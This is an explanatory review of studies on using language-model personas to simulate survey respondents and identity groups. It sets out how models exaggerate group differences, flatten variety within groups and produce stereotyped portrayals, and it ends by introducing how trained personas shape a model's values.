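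*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing samples of the same size. It tested Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B on three American surveys and GPT-6.1-Sol on one. Political party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. Between two samples of real people, the ratio was at most 1.2. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were also 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the simulated answers as in the real ones.

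More capable models did not do better. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on every measure, and in the earlier study Sonnet had a higher median index than the smaller Haiku with both prompts.

### Wrong decisions

To see what harm over-determination might do, Chen and colleagues considered a company or campaign that wants to know which group holds an attitude most strongly. With single answers from Sonnet, the median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real gap for American attitudes and 2.5 times for values. Sonnet also picked the wrong group as the highest in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the values cases.

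Some of the simulated divisions barely existed in the real answers. On whether the government or people themselves should be responsible for providing for everyone, real answers differed by less than 5 points between levels of education, while the model's differed by 74. On questions about values, 28% of Sonnet's comparisons showed a gap of at least 25 points where the real gap was 10 or less. The figure was as high as 41% for Haiku and Llama-3.3-70B. A bank that relied on such a simulation might aim a campaign about trust at one political side and miss most of the distrustful people on the other.

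Small samples inflate these figures too. Even in a survey of real people, the gap between the highest and lowest of several small groups is usually wider than the true gap, and with only 100 respondents, researchers would often pick the wrong group. They could measure how often by repeating the exercise with 100 real answers per question.

### One typical answer or a wider gap

A model could have accurate probabilities for two groups and still produce a caricature of them. In the invented example, 55% of group A and 45% of group B agree. If the model gives the most likely answer for each profile, all of group A agrees and all of group B disagrees, so the simulated η² is 1. Flattening within groups can therefore cause over-determination between them, and Chen and colleagues draw too sharp a contrast when they write that models over-determine groups and do not flatten them.

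If this were the whole explanation, asking for probabilities should have brought the stereotyping index close to zero.

| Median stereotyping index | US attitudes, single answer | US attitudes, probabilities | 63 countries, single answer | 63 countries, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.048 | 0.059 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.054 |

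On values, the index fell by more than half for Llama but hardly changed for Sonnet. On American attitudes, it rose for both Claude models. The medians cover slightly different sets of questions and groups, so small changes mean little. Still, Sonnet's totals became far more accurate when it gave probabilities, but it continued to exaggerate group differences.

Bang and colleagues provide cleaner evidence. For the two open models, they read the probability of each answer directly from the model and sampled answers from the full distribution, so the results were not limited to one typical answer. Party still explained 2.5 to 4.3 times too much.

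They also report separately how far the average answers of Democrats and Republicans were from each other and how much the members of each party varied. In Qwen, on a survey about policy issues, the gap between the parties was 1.84 times the real one, and the spread within each party was 91% of the real one. In GPT-6.1-Sol, the gap was 2.23 times the real one and the spread only 41%. Suppose that there are two equal parties and that party explains 10% of the variation among real people. The contribution of each fault is then easy to work out:

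| Variation explained by party, if the real figure is 10% | Wider gap only | Less variety only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27% | 12% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 36% | 40% | 77% |

These totals are close to the ratios that Bang and colleagues report, 3.2 for Qwen and 7.6 for GPT. Nearly all of Qwen's over-determination comes from placing the parties too far apart. For GPT, lost variety matters about as much as the wider gap. GPT gave a single answer to each question and answered a persona's whole survey at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. The researchers could not read GPT's probabilities, so nobody knows how much of the lost variety came from this procedure.

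An argument by the political scientist Philip Converse may explain the wider gap. He argued in 1964 that most people form opinions issue by issue, and that only those who follow politics closely hold the full set of views that goes with their side. These people probably also write more about politics, so a model that learned about Republicans from their writing would attribute a committed Republican's opinions to an ordinary one.

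### Generated life stories

If a short list of traits produces a stereotype, a more detailed description of the person might avoid it. Moon and colleagues tried this in 2024 with life stories written by language models. Kang's 2026 Berkeley dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models*, presents that work and a later version that uses longer stories.

The method relies on base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. Kang argues that they preserve the many voices in their training text, whereas post-training reduces them to one helpful assistant. The steps are as follows:

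1. A base model answers the request "Tell me about yourself" thousands of times. One narrator, now in their sixties, remembers breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk.
2. The researchers ask each narrator about age, income, education and so on, several times, to estimate the probability of each trait.
3. They match each real respondent with a narrator. The score for a match is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's traits, so probabilities of 0.8 for the right age group and 0.5 for the right education give 0.4.
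4. They add the respondent's real traits to the story and ask the survey questions.

The table shows the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real answers to three Pew surveys. For the traits alone, it gives the better result from two ways of listing them. The bottom row gives the distance between two random halves of the real respondents, which is about as close as any simulation could get.

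| Distance from real answers | Food and medicine | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, traits only | 0.238 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3-70B, with life story | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, traits only | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, with life story | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two halves of the real sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

For Llama, the stories closed between 4% and 14% of the distance to the real sample. For Mixtral, a plain biography came closer to the real sample than the stories did in two of the three surveys. The choice of model mattered more than the kind of persona. On the survey about food and medicine, the post-trained version of Llama-3-70B had a distance of at least 0.41 from the real sample with every kind of persona.

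The later work gives the best evidence that generated stories can help. A base model answered a series of interview questions about its narrator's life, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or drifted into computer code. The stories were about five times as long as those in the earlier work. With Qwen2.5-72B, they reduced the distance from 0.078 with traits alone to 0.047 on questions about food and medicine, and from 0.076 to 0.019 on questions about AI.

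The same work shows that persona labels do not always lead models to exaggerate group differences. Pew had asked Democrats and Republicans to rate both parties on traits such as honesty and intelligence, and the two groups' ratings of the Democrats differed by 1.63 points. When the prompt only listed a persona's traits, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B produced a difference of 0.09 to 0.63, depending on how the prompt listed them. A long life story raised the difference to 0.70, still less than half the real figure. Base models may therefore understate party differences while post-trained models overstate them, though only a test of both on the same questions could confirm this.

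GPT-4o, a post-trained model, came closer to the real difference, at 1.26 points, after other models playing experts such as psychologists had written notes on each life story. But its simulated partisans' answers varied less than half as much as real people's. As a result, Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the spread of the answers, was 3.6 for GPT-4o and 2.2 for people. A researcher who looked only at Cohen's d would conclude that GPT-4o exaggerated the hostility between the parties, when it had understated it.

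### Variety that lasts

Adding variety to simulated answers is only useful if it reflects lasting differences between the simulated people. A real person who supports a carbon tax today will probably support it next week. Bang and colleagues compared how consistently simulated respondents and real people answered, using people who took the same survey twice, ten days apart. Qwen's personas were only 33% to 59% as consistent as people when given backstories, instructions to be diverse or more randomness in the output. These methods weakened the false correlations between opinions mainly by making each persona answer more randomly. A pollster who surveyed these personas twice would see about twice as much change of opinion as in reality.

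Qwen3.8-27B is a post-trained model, so this is not a fair test of the method Kang recommends. But it shows that a more realistic spread of answers is only weak evidence that the simulated people are more realistic.

Bang and colleagues' own method gives each persona lasting differences from its party. It assigns the persona a level of interest in politics, a set of values and, if the persona is not very interested in politics, some opinions that depart from the party line. A prompt might state that the persona's views on taxes are noticeably more liberal than those of most people with similar politics. The researchers then adjust the answers to match published totals for each party. Qwen's personas became 95% as consistent as people, and the correlations between their opinions were more realistic than those from any other method at the same level of consistency. Because the differences are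 random, they make a group of personas more realistic but cannot help a model predict what a particular person thinks.

### Two-hour interviews

For that, researchers need real information about the person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected it from 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spent about two hours talking to each of them about their childhood, family, work and views on society. They also completed surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions again. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate each participant.

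The table shows how often each method gave a participant's own answer to questions from the General Social Survey. The researchers withheld the participant's answers to these questions and removed any that closely resembled something in the interview.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with a paragraph by the participant | 59.7% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographic labels | 60.4% |
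| Opus 5.5 with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with both | 72.8% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic labels scored one point higher than giving everyone the most common answer. Interviews added nine points to the labels' score, and interviews combined with survey answers added twelve. The paragraphs participants wrote about themselves did not help, so a description in a person's own words helps only if it contains something relevant to the questions.

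An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) explains that this figure was relative to how consistent the participants' own answers were, so it doesn't mean that 85% of their answers were predicted correctly. On the same scale, using the interviews gives about 87% in the latest version, but giving everyone the most common answer gives 75%.

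Many of the gains came from ordinary inference. If a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can guess that they have no supervisor at work. The interviews directly contained the answers to about one in ten questions and supported inferring the answers to about another four in ten. With a random fifth of the transcript, the model got 67.1% correct, nearly as good as with the whole transcript, so a much shorter interview might be enough.

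Replacing demographic labels with interviews and survey answers also reduced the stereotyping. With demographic labels, the simulations agreed with the participant 61% of the time and with a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, they agreed with the participant 73% of the time and with the no-information simulation 64% of the time.

| Distortion | Demographic labels | Interview and survey answers | Real participants |
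|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers compared with participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects compared with the real size | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The middle row concerns over-determination. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so ideology explains roughly 32% of the variation with demographic labels, 14% with richer information and 7% among real people. The interviews removed most of the excess, but ideology still explained about twice as much of the variation among simulated participants as among real ones.

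The bottom row matters to anyone using a simulation to plan an experiment. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size. If a simulation made an effect look 4.9 times as large as it is, the researcher would recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed.

Interviews did not help predict what people did with money. In five games about sharing and trust, the average error was 0.27 with demographic labels and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. With either kind of information, the simulated players came closer than real people to the choice that would earn them the most. Park and colleagues suggest that people may describe their values in an interview without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

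Three authors have since founded a company that develops simulations of this kind, though they collected the data before that. The approach is also expensive, as participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. Anyone who has two hours with a person could ask them the survey questions directly, so interviews make sense only if researchers will reuse them for many later questions.

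### Personas from a person's own answers

Survey answers were as useful as interviews in Park and colleagues' study, and they are much cheaper to collect. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) turned people's answers to privacy questions into short written personas. Their system drafts a persona from some of a person's past answers, checks whether a model given that persona predicts the person's known choices, and revises the persona until the model predicts them consistently.

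These personas were 6 to 17 points more accurate at predicting answers to new questions than a model with no information about the person. At best, they predicted 87% of decisions about sharing data correctly. They were also 80% to 95% shorter than the raw answers and easier for a person to read and correct. Fawaz and colleagues compared them with a model that had no persona, so the gain over demographic labels could be smaller.

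Personas based on one survey also reproduced the totals of another survey taken a few years earlier or later. They did worse when the surveys were nearly a decade apart, because both technology and attitudes had changed. A persona made from someone's views on smartphones in the mid-2010s may be a poor guide to what that person would let an AI agent do today.

### Training on survey data

Developers can also train a model on survey answers. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model than Opus 5.5, on some participants' answers and tested it on other participants. When the prompt included interviews and survey answers, training raised Qwen's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. This was higher than Opus's accuracy and about four points below the participants' own consistency. Training also removed more of the distortions than giving Opus the same information did.

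Training could not make up for missing information about the person. A version trained and tested with only demographic labels reached 62.2%, less than two points above Opus with the same labels. If a model has only labels, over-determination seems hard to avoid without losing accuracy, because labels are such weak evidence of what an individual thinks. For most profiles, a well-calibrated prediction would spread probability widely across the possible answers.

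The trained model had also learned from other people's answers to the same questions, an advantage it would not have on a new survey. With the same advantage, a statistical method that used demographic details and survey answers but no language model got 72.6% right. In the money games, the trained model predicted the same choice for nearly everyone, which kept its average error low but erased the differences between people.

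*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* describes a more demanding test, with questions that were not in the model's training data. Error was measured as total variation distance, the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for two distributions to match. On new questions from the same families of surveys as the training data, the trained system had an error of 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics, a reduction of 12%. On a separate set of new questions, the system had an error of 4.7%, while two comparison systems had lower errors of 3.7% and 3.3%.

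## Identity personas compared with what group members say

Survey answers leave out the reasons people would give for them. In 2023, GPT-4 gave an opinion on immigration in the persona of a person with impaired vision, and mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A blind reader could share the opinion and still find the reason absurd. To find such errors, researchers compare what models and group members write, or how they judge the same material.

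### Insiders, outsiders and models

The immigration answer comes from Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States. For each of 16 identities, such as "Black woman", "Baby Boomer" or "non-binary person", 100 people who had the identity answered as themselves, and 100 without it answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open-weight models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored) also answered 100 times as each identity.

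One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Others asked for opinions on political topics that divide the groups, and still others asked people to judge whether messages were toxic or to rewrite complaints positively.

The researchers then used six measures to check whether each model's answers were closer to the insiders' or the outsiders'. Two compared the words in the answers, and two compared sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. The last two compared ratings of the answers on a five-point scale, for example from conservative to liberal.

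On the question about life in America, each persona had 24 comparisons (four models and six measures). The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to group members' in 23 of them for a white person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On the political questions, with 48 comparisons per persona, the models were closer to outsiders in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and for Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for white people. The toxicity and rewriting tasks showed no pattern of this kind, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

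Wang and colleagues attribute the result to how identity appears in training text. A blind person who writes about immigration rarely mentions being blind, so the model cannot link the opinion to the identity. Text that contains the words "blind person" is often written about blind people by someone who can see. The explanation also covers the odd result for white people, who seldom comment on their own race, so such comments come mostly from others.

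If this is right, a name should work better than a label, since authors' names often appear beside their writing. Wang and colleagues tried names such as "Darnell Pierre" in place of "a Black man". For Black men and women, the names usually moved the answers closer to those of group members, with exceptions such as Llama-2's answers for Black men. The names helped less for white men and women.

The finding is weaker than 23 out of 24 makes it look. The six measures all score the same answers, so they are not independent evidence, and insiders and outsiders often did not differ significantly from each other. Some participants also seem to have used a language model. One researcher read eight sets of 100 answers and suspected eight outsiders and no insiders of this for women, and six outsiders and two insiders for non-binary people. These answers stayed in the data. Two of the measures compare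 each model answer only with the closest human answer, so a few machine-written answers among the outsiders could skew the result for these two groups.

### Less variety than real people

The evidence for flattening is stronger. On almost every measure of variety, all four models gave less varied answers than group members did. When asked about being non-binary, the models repeatedly described how hard it is when people ignore one's pronouns. The human participants included a transmasculine person who uses both "he" and "they", and someone who wrote about who "qualifies" as non-binary.

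Across 100 answers, ratings for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall on only three of the scale's five points. The scoring may be part of the reason, because people rated their own answers, while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers after seeing examples of only points 1, 3 and 5. Measures based on the text itself do not have this problem, and they also show less variety in the models' answers than in people's.

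Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which they say rewards the more likely answer and so erases smaller subgroups. This part of their argument is doubtful. Suppose 70% of a group's writers give one answer and 30% give another, and the model assigns probability q to the first. The average penalty in pretraining, called cross-entropy, is

loss = −[0.7 × ln(q) + 0.3 × ln(1 − q)]

The loss is 0.61 when q is 0.7, the true proportion, and 1.39 when q is 0.99. A model that gives nearly all its probability to the majority answer does much worse than one that learns the true proportions, so this objective should preserve minority answers. Post-training is a more likely cause. All four models had gone through some form of it, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it made the GPT models especially flat. They conclude that newer models cannot easily avoid the problem, but if post-training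 causes it, developers could reduce it.

Users can already try a higher temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each word more random. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 used as many unusual words and word pairs as people did, but only because it had started to write nonsense. It still scored below people on the other three measures.

### Does an identity prompt essentialise?

Some developers use identity prompts only to get a wider range of ideas and don't claim to represent anyone. Wang and colleagues object that even this treats identity as a fixed difference between people, which is the essentialism that critics once found in standpoint theory. One of their tasks was to comment on a friend's post about moving to a new planet. Race has no obvious bearing on this task, yet GPT-4 wrote "Hey girl!" when prompted as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when prompted as a white man.

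Real surveys also sort people by race and gender, so labels cannot be the whole objection. But a real respondent's job, family and sense of humour also shape their answers, while a model prompted only with "Black woman" has no other information about the person it is simulating.

Demographic labels weren't necessary for getting varied answers. Wang and colleagues also prompted the models with star signs, personality types, political views and short random descriptions, such as a person with a cat named George. In every model, at least one of these alternatives produced as wide a range of answers as the demographic labels did, and the random descriptions usually produced the widest. The cat tends to turn up in the answers, however, which somewhat inflates their range. A wide range of answers may also miss what a particular group would notice. A model given the star sign Gemini might suggest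 an unusual risk in a new app, but a designer who wants to know whether blind people can use the app needs to ask blind people.

### Marked words

Stereotypes in text are hard to count because many of the words are compliments. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) look for them without a preset word list. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-descriptions for combinations of race and gender, from prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They then looked for words used significantly more often in a group's descriptions than in those for white people or men, the "unmarked" groups they took as the defaults in American writing.

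For each word, the method compares the odds of its appearing in the two sets of texts:

z = [ln(odds in the group's texts) − ln(odds in the default texts)] / standard error

A word counts as marked if z is above 1.96. If "resilience" appears 40 times in 10,000 words by Black personas and 10 times in the same amount of text by white personas, z is about 3.9. With a tenth as much text and counts of 4 and 1, z is 1.2 and the word is not marked. The full method also uses word counts from the other texts to make the results for rare words more stable. For Black women, a word has to pass the test twice, once against white personas and once against men.

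The marked words for Black women included "strength" and "resilience", and those for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate". Middle Eastern personas mentioned religion and headscarves. The marked words for White personas mostly described colouring, such as "blonde" and "freckles". None of the top words was negative, but a model that describes every Black woman as resilient is still stereotyping. Attempts to counter a stereotype can have the same effect. In GPT-3.5, "independent" was a marked word only for women, which suggests that independence is notable only in women.

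*Marked Personas* also compares the models' personas with self-descriptions by Black and white Americans, counting words from a published list of stereotypes. The models used more of these words than the people did. But the list alone would be misleading, since GPT-3.5's white personas contained more of the "Black" stereotype words than its Black personas did. This was because the model also described white men as tall and athletic.

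A marked word can also be accurate, since real Black women may well mention braids more often than white men do. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a better check by comparing how 126 Americans and three models answered the same six questions about their values, skills and average day. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 each played every participant. Their American Indian personas wrote about "ancestors" and "wisdom", and their Hispanic personas about "heritage" and "abuela". Among real participants of every race, the most distinctive words were ordinary ones such as "people", "work" and "time".

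The comparison is slightly unfair because the prompt named a race and the survey's questions did not. A model given only a person's race will write about race. But race remained the main theme even when the prompt added the person's age, gender, job, nationality and relationship status.

### Measuring caricature step by step

Marked words show that two groups' texts differ, but a difference is sometimes appropriate and isn't enough to make a text a caricature. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines caricature as text that exaggerates what sets the persona apart instead of responding to the topic. In its example, GPT-4 wrote mostly about LGBTQ+ issues when simulating a non-binary person commenting on computers and electronics. It wrote about electronics when the persona was an unspecified "person".

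The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 100 texts as the persona on the topic, 100 on the topic as just "a person", and 100 as the persona with no topic.
2. A classifier learns from 80% of the texts to tell the persona's comments on the topic from the "person" comments, and the researchers test it on the rest. This is the test of individuation. If the classifier is right only half the time, the persona has made no difference and cannot be a caricature.
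3. The researchers find the words that separate the texts with only a persona from those with only a topic. From the embeddings of these words they compute a direction that runs from the topic towards the persona.
4. They measure how far the persona's comments on the topic lie in that direction. This is the test of exaggeration.

If c is the average similarity between a set of texts and that direction, then

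exaggeration = [c(persona and topic) − c(topic only)] / [c(persona only) − c(topic only)]

A score of 0 means the text reads like anyone's comments on the topic, and a score of 1 means it reads as if the persona had been given no topic. For example, if the similarities were 0.1 for the persona's comments, −0.2 for the topic alone and 0.4 for the persona alone, the score would be (0.1 + 0.2) / (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.5.

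Every persona passed the individuation test, so the results depend on the exaggeration scores. In simulated forum posts, these were highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. They were also higher for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health than for specific ones such as how to overcome a fear of driving. The easiest remedy is to ask a narrower question, which gives the model something to write about other than the persona.

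A low exaggeration score does not rule out stereotypes. Personas of women had low scores, but when GPT-4 played a woman and was given no topic, it wrote happily about a new vacuum cleaner. Some non-binary people probably do bring up gender when discussing electronics, and a non-binary persona that never did so would misrepresent them too. Applying the test to real forum posts would show how much of the persona's score is exaggeration and how much is accurate, but the researchers did not do this.

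### How the wording of the prompt changes the portrait

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, gave five open-weight models the same identities in nine ways. The prompt could state the identity directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), ask the model to think of such a person, or present an interview in which the person has already answered questions about race and gender. It could identify the person by a label, a label with its category ("a person of gender female"), or just a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia".

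Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were the most stereotyped, with more marked words and less variety than other groups. Although every prompt was in English, about one in ten self-descriptions by Hispanic personas was mostly in another language, a problem particular to that group. Most of these descriptions came from a few kinds of prompt. OLMo-2-32B responded mostly in another language 98.8% of the time when asked to think of a Hispanic person, but never when the same label appeared in an interview.

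In all five models, interviews and surnames reduced the number of marked words. Lutz and colleagues recommend interviews and suggest that names may also help, but their survey results support interviews better than names. For OLMo-2-7B, the model whose answers were closest to real Americans' opinions, the interview format with labels cut the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12. With surnames, the distance stayed at 0.14 in every format. Surnames may therefore reduce stereotypes only because they give the model less information about the person. They can also mislead the model. For example, "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", meant to be a Black American, became a history enthusiast from Paris.

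Larger models did not do better. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B had the most marked words and the least variety. Their survey answers were further from the public's than random answers would have been, because the models were overconfident. Llama-3.3-70B gave one option a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases, although it often identified the most popular option correctly.

### Right facts, wrong voice

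Word counts also don't measure tone. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten caregivers and specialists talk to personas with Down syndrome. The personas came from Persona-L, a design tool whose model looks up real accounts of people's lives before answering. The researchers had added a detector that checks each sentence for stereotypes. In tests on labelled sentences, it scored 99% for stereotypes about Down syndrome, though GPT-4 wrote most of its examples, expanding 30 sentences by the researchers into about 500 more.

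The ten participants found much of the content accurate, including the visual schedules, the checklists and an enthusiasm for Taylor Swift, but they objected to how the personas talked. The answers were long, polished and relentlessly cheerful. One participant complained that "everything has an exclamation point", and another thought the speech was at least three standard deviations too advanced. A detector that checks one sentence at a time cannot easily catch this, because a single happy sentence is harmless and the stereotype appears only when every sentence is happy.

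Some stereotypes came from the menus. Users could not create a persona older than 40 because the database had no accounts beyond that age. Participants took the limit to mean that people with Down syndrome die young.

Nobody with Down syndrome took part. Wang and colleagues warn against letting others speak for disabled people. They give the example of autism, where relatives may press for medical treatment while autistic people ask for accommodations and less stigma. The caregivers knew far more than most outsiders, but people with Down syndrome might dispute some of their judgements, such as which jobs were realistic.

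### Disagreement about hate speech

In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) tested whether personas disagree as real groups do. They used comments that people of known gender, race, religion, politics and sexuality had labelled as hateful or not, and compared the majority labels of pairs of groups, such as men and women. Three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Nemo 12B and Qwen 3 14B, labelled the same comments while playing a member of each group. Llama also did well when a persona had to predict the other group's view, as in "You are a man. Would women consider the following comment to be hate speech?"

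The table shows how well the two groups agreed, as Cohen's kappa (0 is chance).

| Groups compared | Real people | Llama, own view | Llama, predicting the other group | Nemo, own view | Qwen, own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| White and Black | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
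| Straight and gay | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

Llama's personas disagreed far more than real groups do when they gave their own views, but they agreed more than real men and women do when they predicted each other's views. The same model can therefore exaggerate a difference or erase most of it, depending on the question.

The kappa for religion may be exactly zero because one persona called every comment hateful. If the other persona called 60% of them hateful, the two would agree on 60%, which is also the agreement expected by chance. Kappa would be zero whatever share the second persona called hateful.

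Piot and Parapar found that Nemo's personas agreed with real people's labels slightly less than expected by chance, for every group. Its male and female personas disagreed with each other about as often as real men and women did, but about different comments. The similar rate makes Nemo look like the best match, and Piot and Parapar suggest that it may be the best calibrated where group differences matter. Llama's predictions matched real people's labels better. When Llama was prompted to give its own view as a woman, its agreement with real men's labels was only 0.03, and when it was prompted as a woman to predict men's view, agreement rose to 0.43. Piot and Parapar think the second prompt forces the model to take another perspective. It may also work because it asks a factual question about men, in which case it would work as well without the female persona.

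Real annotators also reacted differently to comments about their own group. Black annotators agreed more with everyone else when a comment targeted Black people, while both men and women agreed less with others when a comment targeted their own gender. Llama reproduced part of this pattern, but the other two models did not do so consistently.

Models may also misjudge how people see other groups. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared 193 people with five open models on stereotypes about 50 groups. The models rated marginalised groups, such as Black transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. The distance between the models' and people's ratings was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of 0.32, the typical distance between people's ratings of different traits. The models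 also matched people more closely for some subgroups than for others. On a ratio comparing these differences, every model fell below the chosen threshold of four-fifths for disability, race, nationality, language and social class.

These harsh ratings contrast with the flattering self-descriptions in the other studies. Post-training may discourage insults in prose without changing the associations that appear in a rating. People may also hide prejudice from researchers, so the models' ratings could be closer to what some people privately think. Even then, the models would be poor substitutes in a study of what people say. Arif Khan and colleagues describe two harms: invalid science and epistemic injustice, which means treating a group unfairly as a source of knowledge.

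### How flattening and exaggeration fit together

These results are compatible because some show that personas within a group are too alike, while others show that personas from different groups are too different.

Suppose a reader scores self-descriptions from 0 to 10 for how much they dwell on ethnicity. Real Hispanic writers average 3 and real white writers 2, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. A model's Hispanic personas average 7 and its white personas 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The last column shows how often the reader could correctly guess the writer's group from the score alone, if the groups are the same size and the scores follow bell curves.

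| Invented case | Gap between groups | Spread within each group | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1 | 2 | 60% |
| Less variety only | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| Wider gap only | 6 | 2 | 93% |
| Both | 6 | 1 | 99.9% |

Flattening and exaggeration each make identity look more important than it is, and together they make it look decisive. In the surveys, both raised η² in the same way. In *CoMPosT*, the classifier recognised personas more easily in interviews than in forum posts because the interview answers varied less. Flattening can therefore be mistaken for exaggeration when a test measures only whether groups are distinguishable.

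Both faults occurred together in several of these studies. In Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' study, the personas wrote more about race than real people did and were less varied (1.71 against 1.91 on the study's measure). In Lutz and colleagues' results, the groups with the most marked words tended to have the least variety. Wang and colleagues found flattening in all four models, and a supplementary test showed that identities differed more from one another when the models portrayed them than when outsiders imitated them.

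That last result changes the meaning of the main finding. Suppose that in the invented example, outsiders who imitate Hispanic writers average 5. The model, at 7, is two points from the outsiders and four from the insiders, so it counts as closer to the outsiders even though it exaggerates more than they do. "Closer to outsiders" may often mean a caricature more extreme than the outsiders' own, and a model could produce one even if few of the texts it learned from were so extreme.

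The two faults also need different remedies. Adding randomness can make a group's answers more varied but doesn't change their average. Narrowing the topic may bring that average closer to other people's without adding variety. Llama's predictions about hate speech show the risk of closing that gap completely, which would hide real disagreements between men and women.

### When researchers defend identity personas

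Few researchers defend replacing human participants entirely with models. Wang and colleagues accept that personas may be justified when they supplement human participants (in a pilot study, for example), when a human study would cost too much, or when the material would distress people. They worry least about tasks such as labelling toxic messages, where they found little misportrayal, and most about questions such as what it is like to be a woman, which only members of the group can validly answer. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists further proposals, including simulating elites, small minorities and people from the past, and a "simulate-then-validate" approach that uses models only to choose which hypotheses to test on people.

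A pilot study can tolerate some errors. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) repeated an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of political headlines, with or without feedback from an AI. Some models reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects. A researcher could use such a model to drop an idea that looks hopeless, but should not use it to decide how many participants to recruit or which group will react most strongly. Flattening is a further risk, because if every simulated non-binary person uses "they", the pilot will not reveal that a question about pronouns confuses people who use two sets.

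Simulation is hardest to justify for small minorities. It is attractive because they are expensive to recruit, but non-binary people and people with impaired vision were among the groups that models misportrayed most often. Researchers then need the same people they could not recruit to validate the simulation, though they may not need many. Ten conversations were enough to reveal the cheerful voice that Persona-L's detector was not designed to detect.

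## How personas in training shape a model's values

A persona in a prompt lasts for one conversation, but developers also train a persona into the model itself, which affects every conversation, even when nobody assigns a role. The trained persona matters most for the model's values, because an assistant may have to refuse a request or advise someone in distress without instructions on how to do it. A model trained on a character may learn that character's principles and may also pick up other traits that tend to accompany them in text.

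### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a general account of this in *The Persona Selection Model*. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting a novel or a forum thread requires predicting the people in it. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose responses the model writes in a chat. Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea is original. Jacob Andreas and a writer known as janus each described language models in similar terms in 2022, as did Murray Shanahan and colleagues in 2023.

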